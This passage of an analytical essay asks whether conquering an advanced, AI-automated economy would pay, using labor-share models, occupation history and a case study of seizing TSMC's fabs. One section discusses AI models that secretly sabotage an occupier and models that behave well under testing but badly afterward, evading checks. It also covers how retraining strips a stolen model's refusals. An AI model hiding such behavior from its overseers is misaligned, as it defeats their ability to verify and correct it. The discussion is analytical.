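The invader could instead sell the transmissions to the car company that used to buy them. Brooks expects this to work only for a while. The company would worry about sanctions, damaged transport links, an attack on the factory, and a supplier that might break its promises. So it would look for other suppliers and stop investing in the plant, which would soon fall behind. This would happen more slowly if the company couldn't easily replace what the factory makes, so the argument is weakest for a factory whose product nobody else can supply.

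Occupied France's output fell mainly because it ran short of raw materials, not because its workers resisted, according to Liberman (cited by Occhino and colleagues). This suggests that an occupier needs supplies as well as a compliant population to keep output up. An economy that depends on thousands of specialized foreign parts can run short in more ways than one that needs coal and oil.

Alliances between firms can make them depend on foreign partners for technology, just as they depend on foreign suppliers for production. As research became more expensive and riskier, companies began to share it, often with competitors. IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed in 1992 to develop a new chip together. By one count, such agreements in information technology and biotechnology rose from an average of 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. An invader may therefore capture a firm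 that holds only part of a technology and whose foreign partners no longer want to work with it. The invasion could also damage companies that the invader's own firms depend on for research.

Easier foreign investment reduces how much a country gains by conquering rather than buying what it wants, but not how much an occupier could extract. The yearly flow of foreign direct investment, in which a firm buys or builds a business abroad, rose from about $60 billion in 1985 to $315 billion in 1995. Brooks's example is Canada, which the United States could easily conquer. By 1989 a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American companies, so he saw nothing to gain from an invasion. This reason not to invade disappears wherever a government refuses to let foreigners buy.

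### Why knowledge is hard to extract

The fourth change is that output has come to depend more on skills and research. Kaysen and others argued that workers in such an economy would work less hard under occupation out of nationalism. Brooks accepts Liberman's evidence that a harsh occupier can often prevent this, but gives four other reasons to expect an occupier to extract little.

Skilled people can leave, as Rosecrance pointed out, and they tend to have the money and contacts to get out before others do. Brooks doesn't put much weight on this, because a fast invader can close the borders before most of them go. If their leaving were the only obstacle to extraction, he says, Liberman would probably be right to dismiss it.

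An occupier can't ship skills home the way occupiers once shipped food and machinery. The Soviet Union did take German scientists after World War II, but moving a large part of the workforce would destroy what made it productive. Even captured machines may be worth much less in another country without the people who know how to run and repair them.

New ideas need investors who are willing to take risks, and investors have good reason to distrust an occupier. Brooks draws here on the economists Douglass North, Barry Weingast and Mancur Olson, who argue that people invest when something prevents the ruler from seizing the returns. An invader usually has a short time horizon and faces no courts or elections in the conquered country, so investors have little reason to believe its promises. An investor who would accept a return of 8 percent a year in a safe country would need 20 percent when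 the project succeeded if there were a one-in-ten chance each year of losing everything. Few projects return that much. The occupier could supply the money itself, but then it would have less to invest at home.

Supervision is a further problem, because an occupier has to check that people are working and not helping the resistance. Engineers need closer watching than miners, because a supervisor can easily see whether a miner is digging but not whether an engineer staring out of the window is solving a problem or wasting time. Brooks cites research on companies and states which suggests that tight control from above reduces innovation, so close supervision would also harm the engineers' work more than the miners'.

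The last two losses build up slowly. If an occupation cut a country's yearly growth from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, its output would be about 7 percent lower after five years, and about 26 percent lower after twenty, than without the occupation. A state that wants weapons for a war it expects to finish in three years may not care. Nazi Germany held France for only four years, so the high extraction rate there doesn't necessarily contradict Brooks's argument about innovation.

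Brooks reasons mostly from theory and says that none of his arguments is decisive alone. Nobody can test them directly, because no state has conquered a highly advanced economy since these changes took place. Liberman has figures from real occupations, but those economies worked differently from modern ones. For a modern target, it makes sense to treat the Nazi rates as close to an upper limit and reduce them for each mechanism that applies. The size of the reductions is a matter of judgment, so an analyst should show how the result changes if the reductions are half as large.

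### Can an occupier police a modern economy without ruining it?

Van Evera argues that policing ruins a modern economy because the occupier has to ban the tools people use both to work and to organize. Liberman replied that an occupier can use the same technology to watch people. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Liberman lists bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computerized data banks, which he says have "more Orwellian than libertarian applications." An occupier that can read everyone's messages has less reason to ban the tools used to send them.

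Brooks finds this reply persuasive, but Van Evera did not and repeated his claim in 1999, three years after Liberman's book appeared. He did concede that the growth of cities has made industrial societies easier to police.

Events since then have mostly supported Liberman on this point. China has built advanced technology industries while censoring the internet and monitoring its citizens, so a government can evidently do both without losing a modern economy. A foreign occupier might find this harder, because many Chinese citizens want their country to succeed, while engineers under occupation may want the occupier to fail.

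Surveillance also solves only part of the occupier's problem. It can catch a worker who leaks documents or encourages others to strike, and AI may make this much cheaper, but it can't easily make a frightened researcher propose a risky idea. Liberman's reply therefore works well against Van Evera's claim that the occupier must ban the technology, but less well against Brooks's claim that close supervision discourages innovation. An occupier can accept less innovation if it only wants to keep existing factories running, but not if it wants new products.

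### A checklist for any asset

The same questions apply to a whole country, a single factory or a mine. Several of the reasons below depend on human workers, so automation could weaken them. The losses multiply rather than add. If missing supplies cut output by 30 percent and staff departures cut what remains by 20 percent, the asset produces 56 percent of its former output. The timings are rough.

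| Reason for a low yield | Question to ask about the asset | When the loss begins |
|---|---|---|
| Workers resist | Can they slow or spoil production without the occupier noticing? | At once |
| Skilled people leave | Does it need people who could get out before the borders close? | At once |
| The value can't be moved | Would it work in the conqueror's country without its present staff? | When the occupier tries to move it |
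| Supplies stop | Which parts, materials and services come from places the occupier doesn't control? | When stocks run out |
| Customers and partners switch | How quickly could they replace it? | Within months or years |
| Investors stay away | How much new money does it need to remain useful? | Over several years |
| Supervision discourages innovation | Does its value come from new ideas or from repeating a known process? | Over several years |
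| Security controls block information | Does it need open communication, or can the occupier monitor the network and leave it running? | When the controls begin |

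## What changes when machines do the work

Most of the losses in that checklist come from people. The argument for a revival of conquest is that, with AI, an occupier's gains no longer depend on them. American workers still receive more than half of what businesses produce, and an occupier could collect that money only by keeping millions of people at their jobs and taxing them. If AI systems do the same work for less, firms pay less to workers and more to the owners of machines, buildings, energy and land. An occupier can declare itself the owner of all of these.

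Economists measure this shift with the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest is property income, which goes to the owners of capital, land and natural resources. The LessWrong post that imagined the annexation of Mexico assumes that nearly all income will become property income and that a conqueror can collect it. Economists have written much more about how far the labor share might fall than about whether an occupier could collect the income that workers lose.

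### A worked example

In an illustrative example, an occupied country produces 100 a year. The occupier takes 20 percent of labor income, because people who lose more than that hide their earnings or stop trying. It takes 60 percent of property income and leaves the rest to pay for repairs and managers.

| Case | From labor income | From property income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share of 60 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
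| Labor share of 20 | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Labor share of 20, sabotage halves output | 2 | 24 | 26 |

The figure of 36 is already good for an occupier, close to the average Liberman found for Nazi Germany. The fall in the labor share adds 16, but sabotage then takes away more than that.

If *s* is the share of output that survives sabotage and *ℓ* is the labor share, the occupier's part of the original output is

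*s × (0.2ℓ + 0.6(1 − ℓ)) = s × (0.6 − 0.4ℓ)*

Each 10-point fall in the labor share therefore adds only 4 points of output to the occupier's total. Once the labor share is 20, that total falls back to 36 if sabotage destroys 31 percent of output or if the occupier can collect only 40 percent of property income.

The 60 percent rate is the most doubtful number in the example. Property income includes profits from patents, brands and foreign contracts as well as machine earnings, and much of the profit from those other sources would disappear after an invasion. If half of the 80 in property income came from such sources and the occupier could take only 10 percent of that half, it would collect 32 in total, less than it got from the economy that ran on human work. A falling labor share helps a conqueror only if the income shifts to assets that stay in the country and keep working.

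### What economic models predict

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) works out what happens once AI can do every kind of useful work, given enough computing power. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. The economy can keep growing without more of other kinds of work, such as hospitality or the arts. As computing power accumulates, firms automate all the bottlenecks, and from then on a worker earns at most what the computing power needed to replace her would cost. If a machine can do an accountant's job for $30,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant more than that.

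Computing power keeps growing in this model, while the amount of human work stays the same. The labor share therefore falls toward zero. It can be no higher than

*H / (Q + H)*

where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human work.

Restrepo roughly estimates that each person can do between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all machines together can currently do 10²¹. With eight billion people, *H* is at least 8,000 times *Q*. To bring the ceiling on the labor share down to 20 percent, *Q* has to be four times *H*, so computing power must grow by a factor of between 32,000 and 32 million. If it doubled every year, that would take about 15 to 25 years. It would take less time if AI could do a job with much less computing than a brain uses.

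The LessWrong post predicts that wages will collapse, but Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Scarce land or energy could break that result. But the argument for conquest doesn't require wages to collapse. Suppose labor income stays at 60 while property income grows from 40 to 240. The labor share falls to 20 percent, and at the same rates as before the occupier takes 156, of which 12 still comes from workers and 144 now comes from owners.

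In other models, the labor share falls only under narrower conditions. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labor income can survive even near full automation. It collapses only if the loss of tasks that need people outweighs the extra productivity that machines give the remaining workers, along with other changes in the economy.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the labor share depends on what AI can do alone. If people still have to supply some of the thinking behind every product, the labor share changes little in the long run. If AI takes over some essential tasks but not others, workers move to the remaining ones, where they are scarce and well paid. Capital receives nearly all income only when AI can do all the essential work. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share settles at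 about 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60 percent if new tasks balance the lost ones. With a labor share of 40 percent, the occupier in the example would take 44.

People may also keep paying for human work that machines could do, because they want to watch human musicians and athletes. In the simplest model in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human performances at most 1. With one unit of human work per person and 2 units of machine-made goods, about 12 percent of spending goes to human work. That share rises to 52 percent with 5 units of machine-made goods and 99 percent with 10, because by then more machine-made goods add almost no satisfaction.

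Forethought still expects the labor share to fall toward zero, partly because AI will keep inventing new things that people want. It compares this to Coca-Cola, whose original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. Nobody else makes exactly that drink, but companies have invented many others.

A labor share that stayed high for this reason would give a country little protection, because an occupier that wants military power doesn't need concerts. People are an obstacle to conquest only while the occupier needs them to make what it came for, and the labor share counts a singer's pay the same as a chip engineer's.

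### Where the labor share stands now

The labor share of American businesses outside farming was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share stayed between about 60 and 65 percent from World War II until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year may be the only one since 1929 in which American workers received less than half of the country's income.

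These changes are large by historical standards but have little effect in the example, where a fall from 62.5 to 53 percent raises the occupier's total from 35 to about 39. The decline also began long before modern AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs of it replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

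At the pace of recent decades, the American labor share would take at least another 66 years to fall from 53 percent to 20. It has fallen by 7 to 12 points in about 25 years, or 0.3 to 0.5 points a year. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) gives a slower pace for past declines, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, but notes that AI could automate a broader range of tasks more quickly than earlier technologies did. In its most severe scenario, automation takes over another 10 percent of private-sector tasks. Anyone who argues that a falling labor share will soon make conquest profitable is therefore predicting a sharp break with the trend.

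A single quarter of data can't show such a break. Reuters reported a second-quarter labor share of 52.8 percent, but a later revision raised it by at least 0.2 points, which is as much as the share has typically fallen in a year.

### What flight means for an AI system

A fast invader may trap most skilled people, as Brooks argued, but an owner can send model weights abroad much faster than people can leave. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a careful owner will already have copies in other countries.

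An occupier loses an engineer's work when she escapes, but if someone sends a copy of an AI model abroad, the occupier can still run the original and loses only exclusive use of it. To deny the occupier the model, the owner must also delete every copy left in the country. The occupier would then have the data centers but none of the owner's models to run on them, and encryption or remote locks on the chips could make the hardware useless too.

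An occupier may be able to replace a deleted model easily. A state strong enough to conquer an advanced economy probably has AI of its own, and it can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. The occupier then loses only the difference in quality between the deleted model and its best substitute. That difference could be large for a specialized system that runs one factory, since perhaps nobody else has trained anything similar.

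### AI systems that refuse a new master

The occupiers Liberman studied used threats, such as withholding ration cards, to make people work. Those threats have no obvious effect on an AI model. But a model's behavior depends on its training, and a developer can train it to refuse to work for someone who has stolen it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct that the company tries to produce through training. Under this constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. Even then, it should not deceive or sabotage the people running it, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic does not want Claude's own judgment about who is legitimately in charge to become an excuse for such behavior.

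For an occupier, this would be like taking over a factory whose workers go on strike but leave the machines intact and agree to retraining. Output would stop until the occupier found a way around the strike, but this would do much less damage than the sabotage in the worked example.

An occupier could get around the refusal in several ways. It could hide what had happened, since a model has only the information it gets from its training, instructions and tools. A copy that schedules warehouse deliveries might see the same kinds of orders as the week before and have no strong evidence that anything was wrong. The occupier could also retrain the model, since people who hold a model's weights can usually remove its refusals with a small fraction of the training it took to build it. Some copies might also keep working despite good evidence of theft, because training doesn't always produce what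 a developer intends.

The refusal would therefore mostly delay, rather than stop, a state with competent AI engineers. It would work better against an occupier that had captured only access to the model, such as a company's account with a provider abroad. The provider could close the account, and the occupier would have no weights to retrain.

A government could ask developers for models that secretly do bad work for an invader. Such models might deter an attack, but they would be dangerous in peacetime. They could sabotage their rightful owners' work if they mistakenly detected an invasion or if a hacker faked the signs of one.

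An occupier that feared hidden sabotage would have to supervise the model, which brings back Brooks's problem of the engineer staring out of the window. Some of this supervision is easier with machines, because the occupier can test a copy on thousands of tasks whose answers it already knows and record everything the copy does. But a model trained to behave well during testing and badly afterward could pass these checks, and every copy would have the same flaw.

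### Know-how that fits in a file

Occupiers have usually needed local staff because the staff knew things that nobody had written down. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) analyzes a similar problem inside companies. In its model, a local manager has a physical asset, such as a café, and an information asset, such as knowledge of what the neighborhood likes to eat. The café is worth nothing without the knowledge. As long as the knowledge exists only in the manager's head, headquarters gains no advantage from owning the café, and the business does better if the manager owns it.

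If an occupier takes the place of headquarters, the model explains why captured firms yield less than their captors expect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI changes this result by codifying the knowledge, which means putting it into a form that others can store and use. AI systems digitize records that people once had to search by hand, learn unspoken skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person could have noticed. The results are stored in databases and model weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. Someone who owns both these files and the building no longer needs the manager.

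Codified know-how can make a captured business easier to run, but only if the occupier gets the know-how too. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and whether to call in more staff. An invader that took the shops and the system could have run the shops with almost any workers, but without the system it would have had only ovens and some managers used to following instructions. Codifying know-how often moves it to a central site, which may be in another country.

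Much know-how is still not in any file. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give as examples dexterity, reading other people's moods, and handling rare situations with little data to learn from. They expect this human advantage to shrink, but the labor share suggests that it still matters a great deal in 2026. Businesses would not spend more than half their output on people whose work they could cheaply replace. The share also reflects bargaining and regulation, so it is only a rough sign of how much know-how remains with people.

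Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that local decisions may work better than central ones in times of turbulence. An invasion is an extreme case, in which power fails, parts don't arrive, and damaged machines behave in ways the training data never covered. Even a business that machines can run on an ordinary day may still need its experienced staff to restart it after a war. The occupier would need them most in the first months, when they would also be most likely to be hostile or gone.

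### Investors and innovation under automation

Automation does little to reassure investors, because a lender who thinks an occupier will confiscate a factory has the same reason not to finance it whether people or robots work there. The resulting loss of output is larger in a fast-growing economy. If an AI economy would have grown by 20 percent a year and the occupation cut that to 5 percent, output after five years would be 49 percent lower than it would have been without the occupation, compared with about 7 percent in the earlier example of a slow-growing economy. The occupied economy might still be larger than when it was seized, but it would have fallen far behind those that stayed free.

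An occupier would no longer need outside investors if the captured machines could build more machines. Forethought describes an economy in which capital reproduces itself without human labor, and an occupier could expand such an economy by reinvesting part of its output. But the occupier would need the whole chain of production, from mines to chip factories. Few countries contain all of it, so Brooks's point about missing foreign parts applies to robots as much as to cars.

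Innovation could change more. In an extension of his model, Restrepo lets computing power do scientific work as well, so knowledge grows with the number of computers rather than the number of scientists. An occupier that held the computers could then do research without relying on scientists, whom fear might make cautious. That would remove Brooks's objection about close supervision, at least for research that needs no people.

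Partial automation could make a knowledge economy harder for an occupier to exploit, even if full automation would later make it easier. In *National Power After AI*, a 2021 CSET paper, Daniels and Chang expect AI to make productive scientists and engineers more important to national power, because it multiplies what each of them can do. If one researcher with AI does the work of ten, an occupier that drives her away loses ten researchers' output. AI could do far less research by itself when they wrote, so their forecast may hold only for a short time.

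### What states would want from one another

Calculating the profit from conquest assumes that states want more output, but Daniels and Chang argue that AI may change what states want as well as what they can do. They give the example of the Industrial Revolution. Before it, productivity rose slowly, so taking land was one of the main ways for a group to become richer and safer. Afterward, states had the same ultimate aims, but conquest became a worse way to achieve them because states could apply new technology at home and trade for what they lacked.

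AI could strengthen that pattern, because fast growth at home makes building more attractive than conquest. Daniels and Chang do not predict a return to conquest, but they worry about a broad move toward authoritarian government and greater use of information warfare, in which a state manipulates another country's public opinion or markets. They suggest that China might decide AI-made propaganda is its best chance of absorbing Taiwan. A state that won over a population this way would get the territory with its factories undamaged and their staff still at work, which an invader could not expect.

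They also expect AI to reduce the cost of controlling a population, which is one of an occupier's main expenses. In East Germany, more than 1.5 percent of the population worked for the secret police or informed for it. The same proportion in a country of 50 million would be 750,000 people, and a foreign occupier would have trouble finding that many it could trust. Automated surveillance needs far fewer people. But many people in an automated economy would live on property income, so an occupier that takes most of it may have to support them or face more unrest than the surveillance can contain.

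If AI lets every advanced country produce far more than its people need, a government might have less reason to risk a war of conquest. Suppose the conqueror's economy and the target's both grow tenfold. The 52 in the example becomes 520, but that is the same fraction of what the conqueror already has, and its people would notice the extra income less because they are already rich.

Some goods would stay scarce, however. Forethought lists natural resources among the goods whose supply may not grow, along with "contest goods", which are valuable because one side has more of them than the other. Military equipment is a contest good. A state that has ten times as many drones is no safer if its rival does too, so it may want the rival's chips and minerals no matter how rich it becomes. Abundance would therefore weaken the motive for conquest much less in a government that wants to be stronger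 than its neighbors than in one that wants comfort.

Abundance could also make war more likely by reducing trade. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a path on which robots and cheap solar power make states more self-sufficient. They trade less, so the threat of losing trade no longer deters them from war, and each prepares for war because the others are doing so. Self-sufficient states also need less of what their neighbors produce, so fear of a rival would motivate such a war more than hope of profit.

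## What a captured chip factory is worth

People who think AI will revive conquest often point to Taiwan, where one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the chips that AI runs on. TSMC manufactures chips for firms that design their own, including Nvidia and Apple. It makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the think tank IAPS. The paper compares computing power to oil because both are scarce, concentrated and useful to armies as well as companies. But a chip factory depends on foreign suppliers and specialists far more than an oil field does.

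### How much of the industry is in Taiwan

TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and kept 66.4 percent of it after production costs, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). The company expected $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter, which would bring the year's total to about $176 billion. It also raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

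TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers old and new chips from all of TSMC's plants, including those outside Taiwan. Estimates of Taiwan's share depend on which chips count as advanced. Chipmakers label each generation of technology in nanometers, and newer generations have smaller numbers. An older estimate by the research firm TrendForce, cited in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, gave Taiwan 68 percent of capacity at 16 nanometers and below, and 80 percent of the capacity that uses the most advanced printing machines. TrendForce now expects Taiwan's share of advanced output to fall to about 55 percent by 2030, according to the trade site SemiMedia.

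Much of that fall would come from Arizona, where TSMC has committed $265 billion. Its first fab there makes 4-nanometer chips and contributes to profits. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, the second fab is due to receive its equipment this quarter and the third in September 2027. TSMC also plans a 3-nanometer fab in Japan, where it already has a plant for older chips. Its German venture will make older chips for cars and industry.

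Production is moving to the United States slowly, though. In January, the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming predicted that less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production would be there by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). TSMC has since added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, but it is also building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. Most of the world's best fabs will probably remain in Taiwan for the rest of this decade.

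### What a fab needs to keep running

An advanced wafer, the silicon disc on which a fab makes chips, goes through about a thousand steps over roughly three months. If one type of machine stops working, the whole line soon stops.

The hardest machines to replace use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. A fab needs them for chips of 5 nanometers and below, according to the OECD, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Inside each machine, a laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. This gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and other parts wear out. ASML's engineers service the machines on site with parts from the company's suppliers. American, Japanese and European firms supply and service most of the other equipment.

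A fab also uses up very pure chemicals and gases. Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive coating for advanced chips, which spoils after some months, so an occupier couldn't stockpile it for years. TSMC's finance chief said in July that varied suppliers and safety stocks had kept the effects of conflicts in the Middle East manageable, according to ChinaTechNews' *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). An occupier under an embargo might have only the stocks it captured, with no other suppliers to turn to. Electricity could run out even sooner, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than a month's supply of natural gas.

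Design software and customers' designs matter less at first, because the fab already has the masks for its current products, the plates that carry each chip's pattern. An occupier could keep printing an Nvidia chip without Nvidia's permission, but couldn't easily bring in new designs without American software and the customer's engineers. Captured Nvidia wafers also wouldn't be enough to build a working AI computer, because a finished AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korean companies.

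TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan. Their experience is hard to reproduce even with the owner's help. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to reach commercial production, and it was still increasing its output in mid-2026. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) describes how hard it is to restore technical expertise that the United States lost long ago. An occupier would have one advantage over Arizona, because many of the suppliers are already in Taiwan. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that no other country could match that supply chain (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*).

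The table gives a rough estimate, for each input, of how fast output would fall if only that input stopped. Nobody has measured these rates in a seized fab, so the estimates are judgments based on how fabs work.

| What stops | When output starts to fall | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once | Production stops and many unfinished wafers are lost |
| Half of the experienced engineers | Within days | Output falls by a quarter to a half in the first month |
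| Servicing and parts for EUV machines | Within weeks | About 15 percent of the machines still working fail each month |
| Parts for other machines | After one to three months | Each line stops when its scarcest type of machine fails |
| Chemicals and gases | After one to six months | Lines stop as stocks run out or spoil |
| Design software and new designs | After a year or more | The fab keeps making chips that grow out of date |

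If 15 percent of the working EUV machines failed each month, 38 percent would still work after six months and 14 percent after a year, for a first-year average of about 48 percent. If missing staff and chemicals cut the remaining output by a third, the most advanced lines would produce about 32 percent of their normal output that year. That figure would rise to 51 percent if the occupier's engineers held the failure rate to 5 percent a month by taking parts from broken machines.

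### Nexperia and the two halves of a supply chain

A dispute over Nexperia, a much simpler chipmaker, gives some evidence of what happens when one side controls only part of a production process. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic chips that car companies buy in huge numbers. It makes many of its wafers in Europe, but in 2025 a plant in Dongguan, China, cut up and packaged about 70 percent of the resulting chips.

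On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside control. China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers on several continents warned of shortages, and Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico. Later in October, Nexperia stopped sending wafers to the packaging plant in Dongguan. The plant lost its usual supply, and the Dutch side could no longer package its wafers there.

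China began allowing some exports in November 2025, and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the company remained divided. In September 2026, a Chinese court froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets, which Nexperia said would not affect its daily operations (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang for damages it puts at $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

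A Dutch court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech the same month, with penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials the court put in charge are now looking for investors. Wingtech says they have proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

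Wingtech has lost heavily, with its shares down more than 70 percent this year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The Dutch government did not gain what Wingtech lost. It protected some technology and factories in Europe, but European carmakers went short of chips as a result.

The case supports Brooks's point about captured transmission factories, and it happened without fighting. It is an imperfect guide to Taiwan because the Dutch government wanted to keep production in Europe, not to profit from it, and had the law and most of the staff in the Netherlands on its side, while an invader of Taiwan would have neither. TSMC also has more of its production chain in one place, including much of its packaging, though the parts that come from abroad are much harder to replace than the packaging of a simple car chip.

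### Switching off the machines or blowing them up

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that military force would make the company's fabs inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, parts, software and fault-finding. He had an interest in discouraging an attack, but what a fab needs suggests that he was broadly right about the newest lines. His claim is less convincing for older lines, because Chinese companies already run similar ones.

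ASML may be able to stop the most advanced lines at once. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Its sources said this applied to the EUV machines. Neither ASML nor TSMC commented, and how the shutdown would work is not public.

Whether a remote shutdown would work depends on its design, because an invader could cut the network connection before anyone sent the command. A machine that needed regular permission from ASML would stop anyway, while one that waited for a shutdown signal would keep running until it needed service. The occupier might also be able to reverse a software shutdown, given enough time and the right engineers. Remote disabling is therefore most useful for making the loss of output immediate and certain. Without it, ASML could still cause much of the same loss within a year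 by withholding parts and staff.

*Broken Nest*, a 2021 paper by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. The threat was meant to make the island costly to take and of little use afterward. The paper suggested an automatic mechanism, so that China would believe the threat, and plans to evacuate skilled engineers.

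Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that this was unnecessary because TSMC couldn't make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. In 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton said that people had discussed blowing up TSMC, and Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate it. Taiwan would need the fabs to recover from a war, and its people would take a plan to destroy them as a sign that their ally cares more about the chips than about the Taiwanese.

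The plan is also flawed as a deterrent because it takes away only what China could earn by running the fabs, which may not be much. If China mainly wanted to deprive the United States of chips, demolishing the fabs would achieve that.

### A rough yearly value

The estimate below of the fabs' use value, after running costs, starts with TSMC's revenue of $176 billion and assumes that 90 percent of it, or $158 billion, comes from Taiwan. Chips of 5 nanometers and below, which need EUV machines, brought in 69 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter. If that share holds for all revenue from Taiwan, the lines that use EUV machines earn $109 billion and the others earn $49 billion.

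Running costs are harder to estimate. 张 reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* that TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 percent, so its costs were about 41 percent of revenue. Part of that is depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment TSMC has already bought, which an occupier wouldn't have to pay. The estimate therefore sets running costs at 25 percent of normal revenue. It also assumes they don't fall when output does, since a half-idle fab still needs clean air, electricity and staff. An occupier can avoid these costs only by closing a line completely.

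| Case | Output of EUV lines | Output of other lines | Prices, compared with TSMC's | Value in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners or soldiers wreck the fabs | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Only the older lines run, at half output | 0 | 50% | 80% | $7 billion |
| Foreign servicing stops, but most staff stay | 32% | 70% | 80% | $16 billion |
| The same, but advanced chips are worth double to the occupier | 32% | 70% | 200% for advanced chips, 80% for others | $58 billion |
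| Staff, suppliers and customers all cooperate | 80% | 80% | 100% | $87 billion |

The prices are lower because an occupier would lose customers. North American companies provided 79 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, 张 reports, and most of them would not, or legally could not, buy from an occupier. In the third case, the EUV lines barely cover their running costs at these prices, and nearly all of the $16 billion comes from older chips.

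The fourth case doubles the price to account for American rules that keep China from buying the best AI chips. Under those rules, a Chinese company might gain far more from one than TSMC would charge to make it. But if 15 percent of the EUV machines kept failing each month, the most advanced lines would produce less than 5 percent of their normal output in the second year. The occupier would do better to close them, and the yearly value would drop to about $15 billion.

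An occupier could also seize unfinished and unsold wafers. TSMC holds about 82 days of inventory, which would have cost roughly $14 billion to produce at third-quarter rates. Some of that inventory is abroad, and the occupier could seize the rest only once.

China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year. The case with full cooperation would add about 0.4 percent to that, and the third case less than 0.1 percent, before subtracting the cost of the war. TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast implies yearly sales about a fifth higher than the 2026 total, so next year's gains could be larger, but raising them by a fifth would still leave both below 1 percent of China's output.

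These values also shrink with time, because a captured fab stays at the technology it had on the day of the invasion. TSMC now gets 41 percent of its wafer revenue from 2- and 3-nanometer chips, which were not in mass production before the end of 2022. Wei told analysts in July that a new process takes five to seven years to develop, build and bring to full production. To keep up, an occupier would have to match TSMC's yearly investment of more than $60 billion without ASML's new machines.

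### What a rival would lose

Even if the fabs are ruined, an attacker can gain a lot by depriving a rival of their chips. The gain depends on how much of the rival's supply comes from Taiwan, how soon the rival could replace it, and how much the attacker loses from the same destruction.

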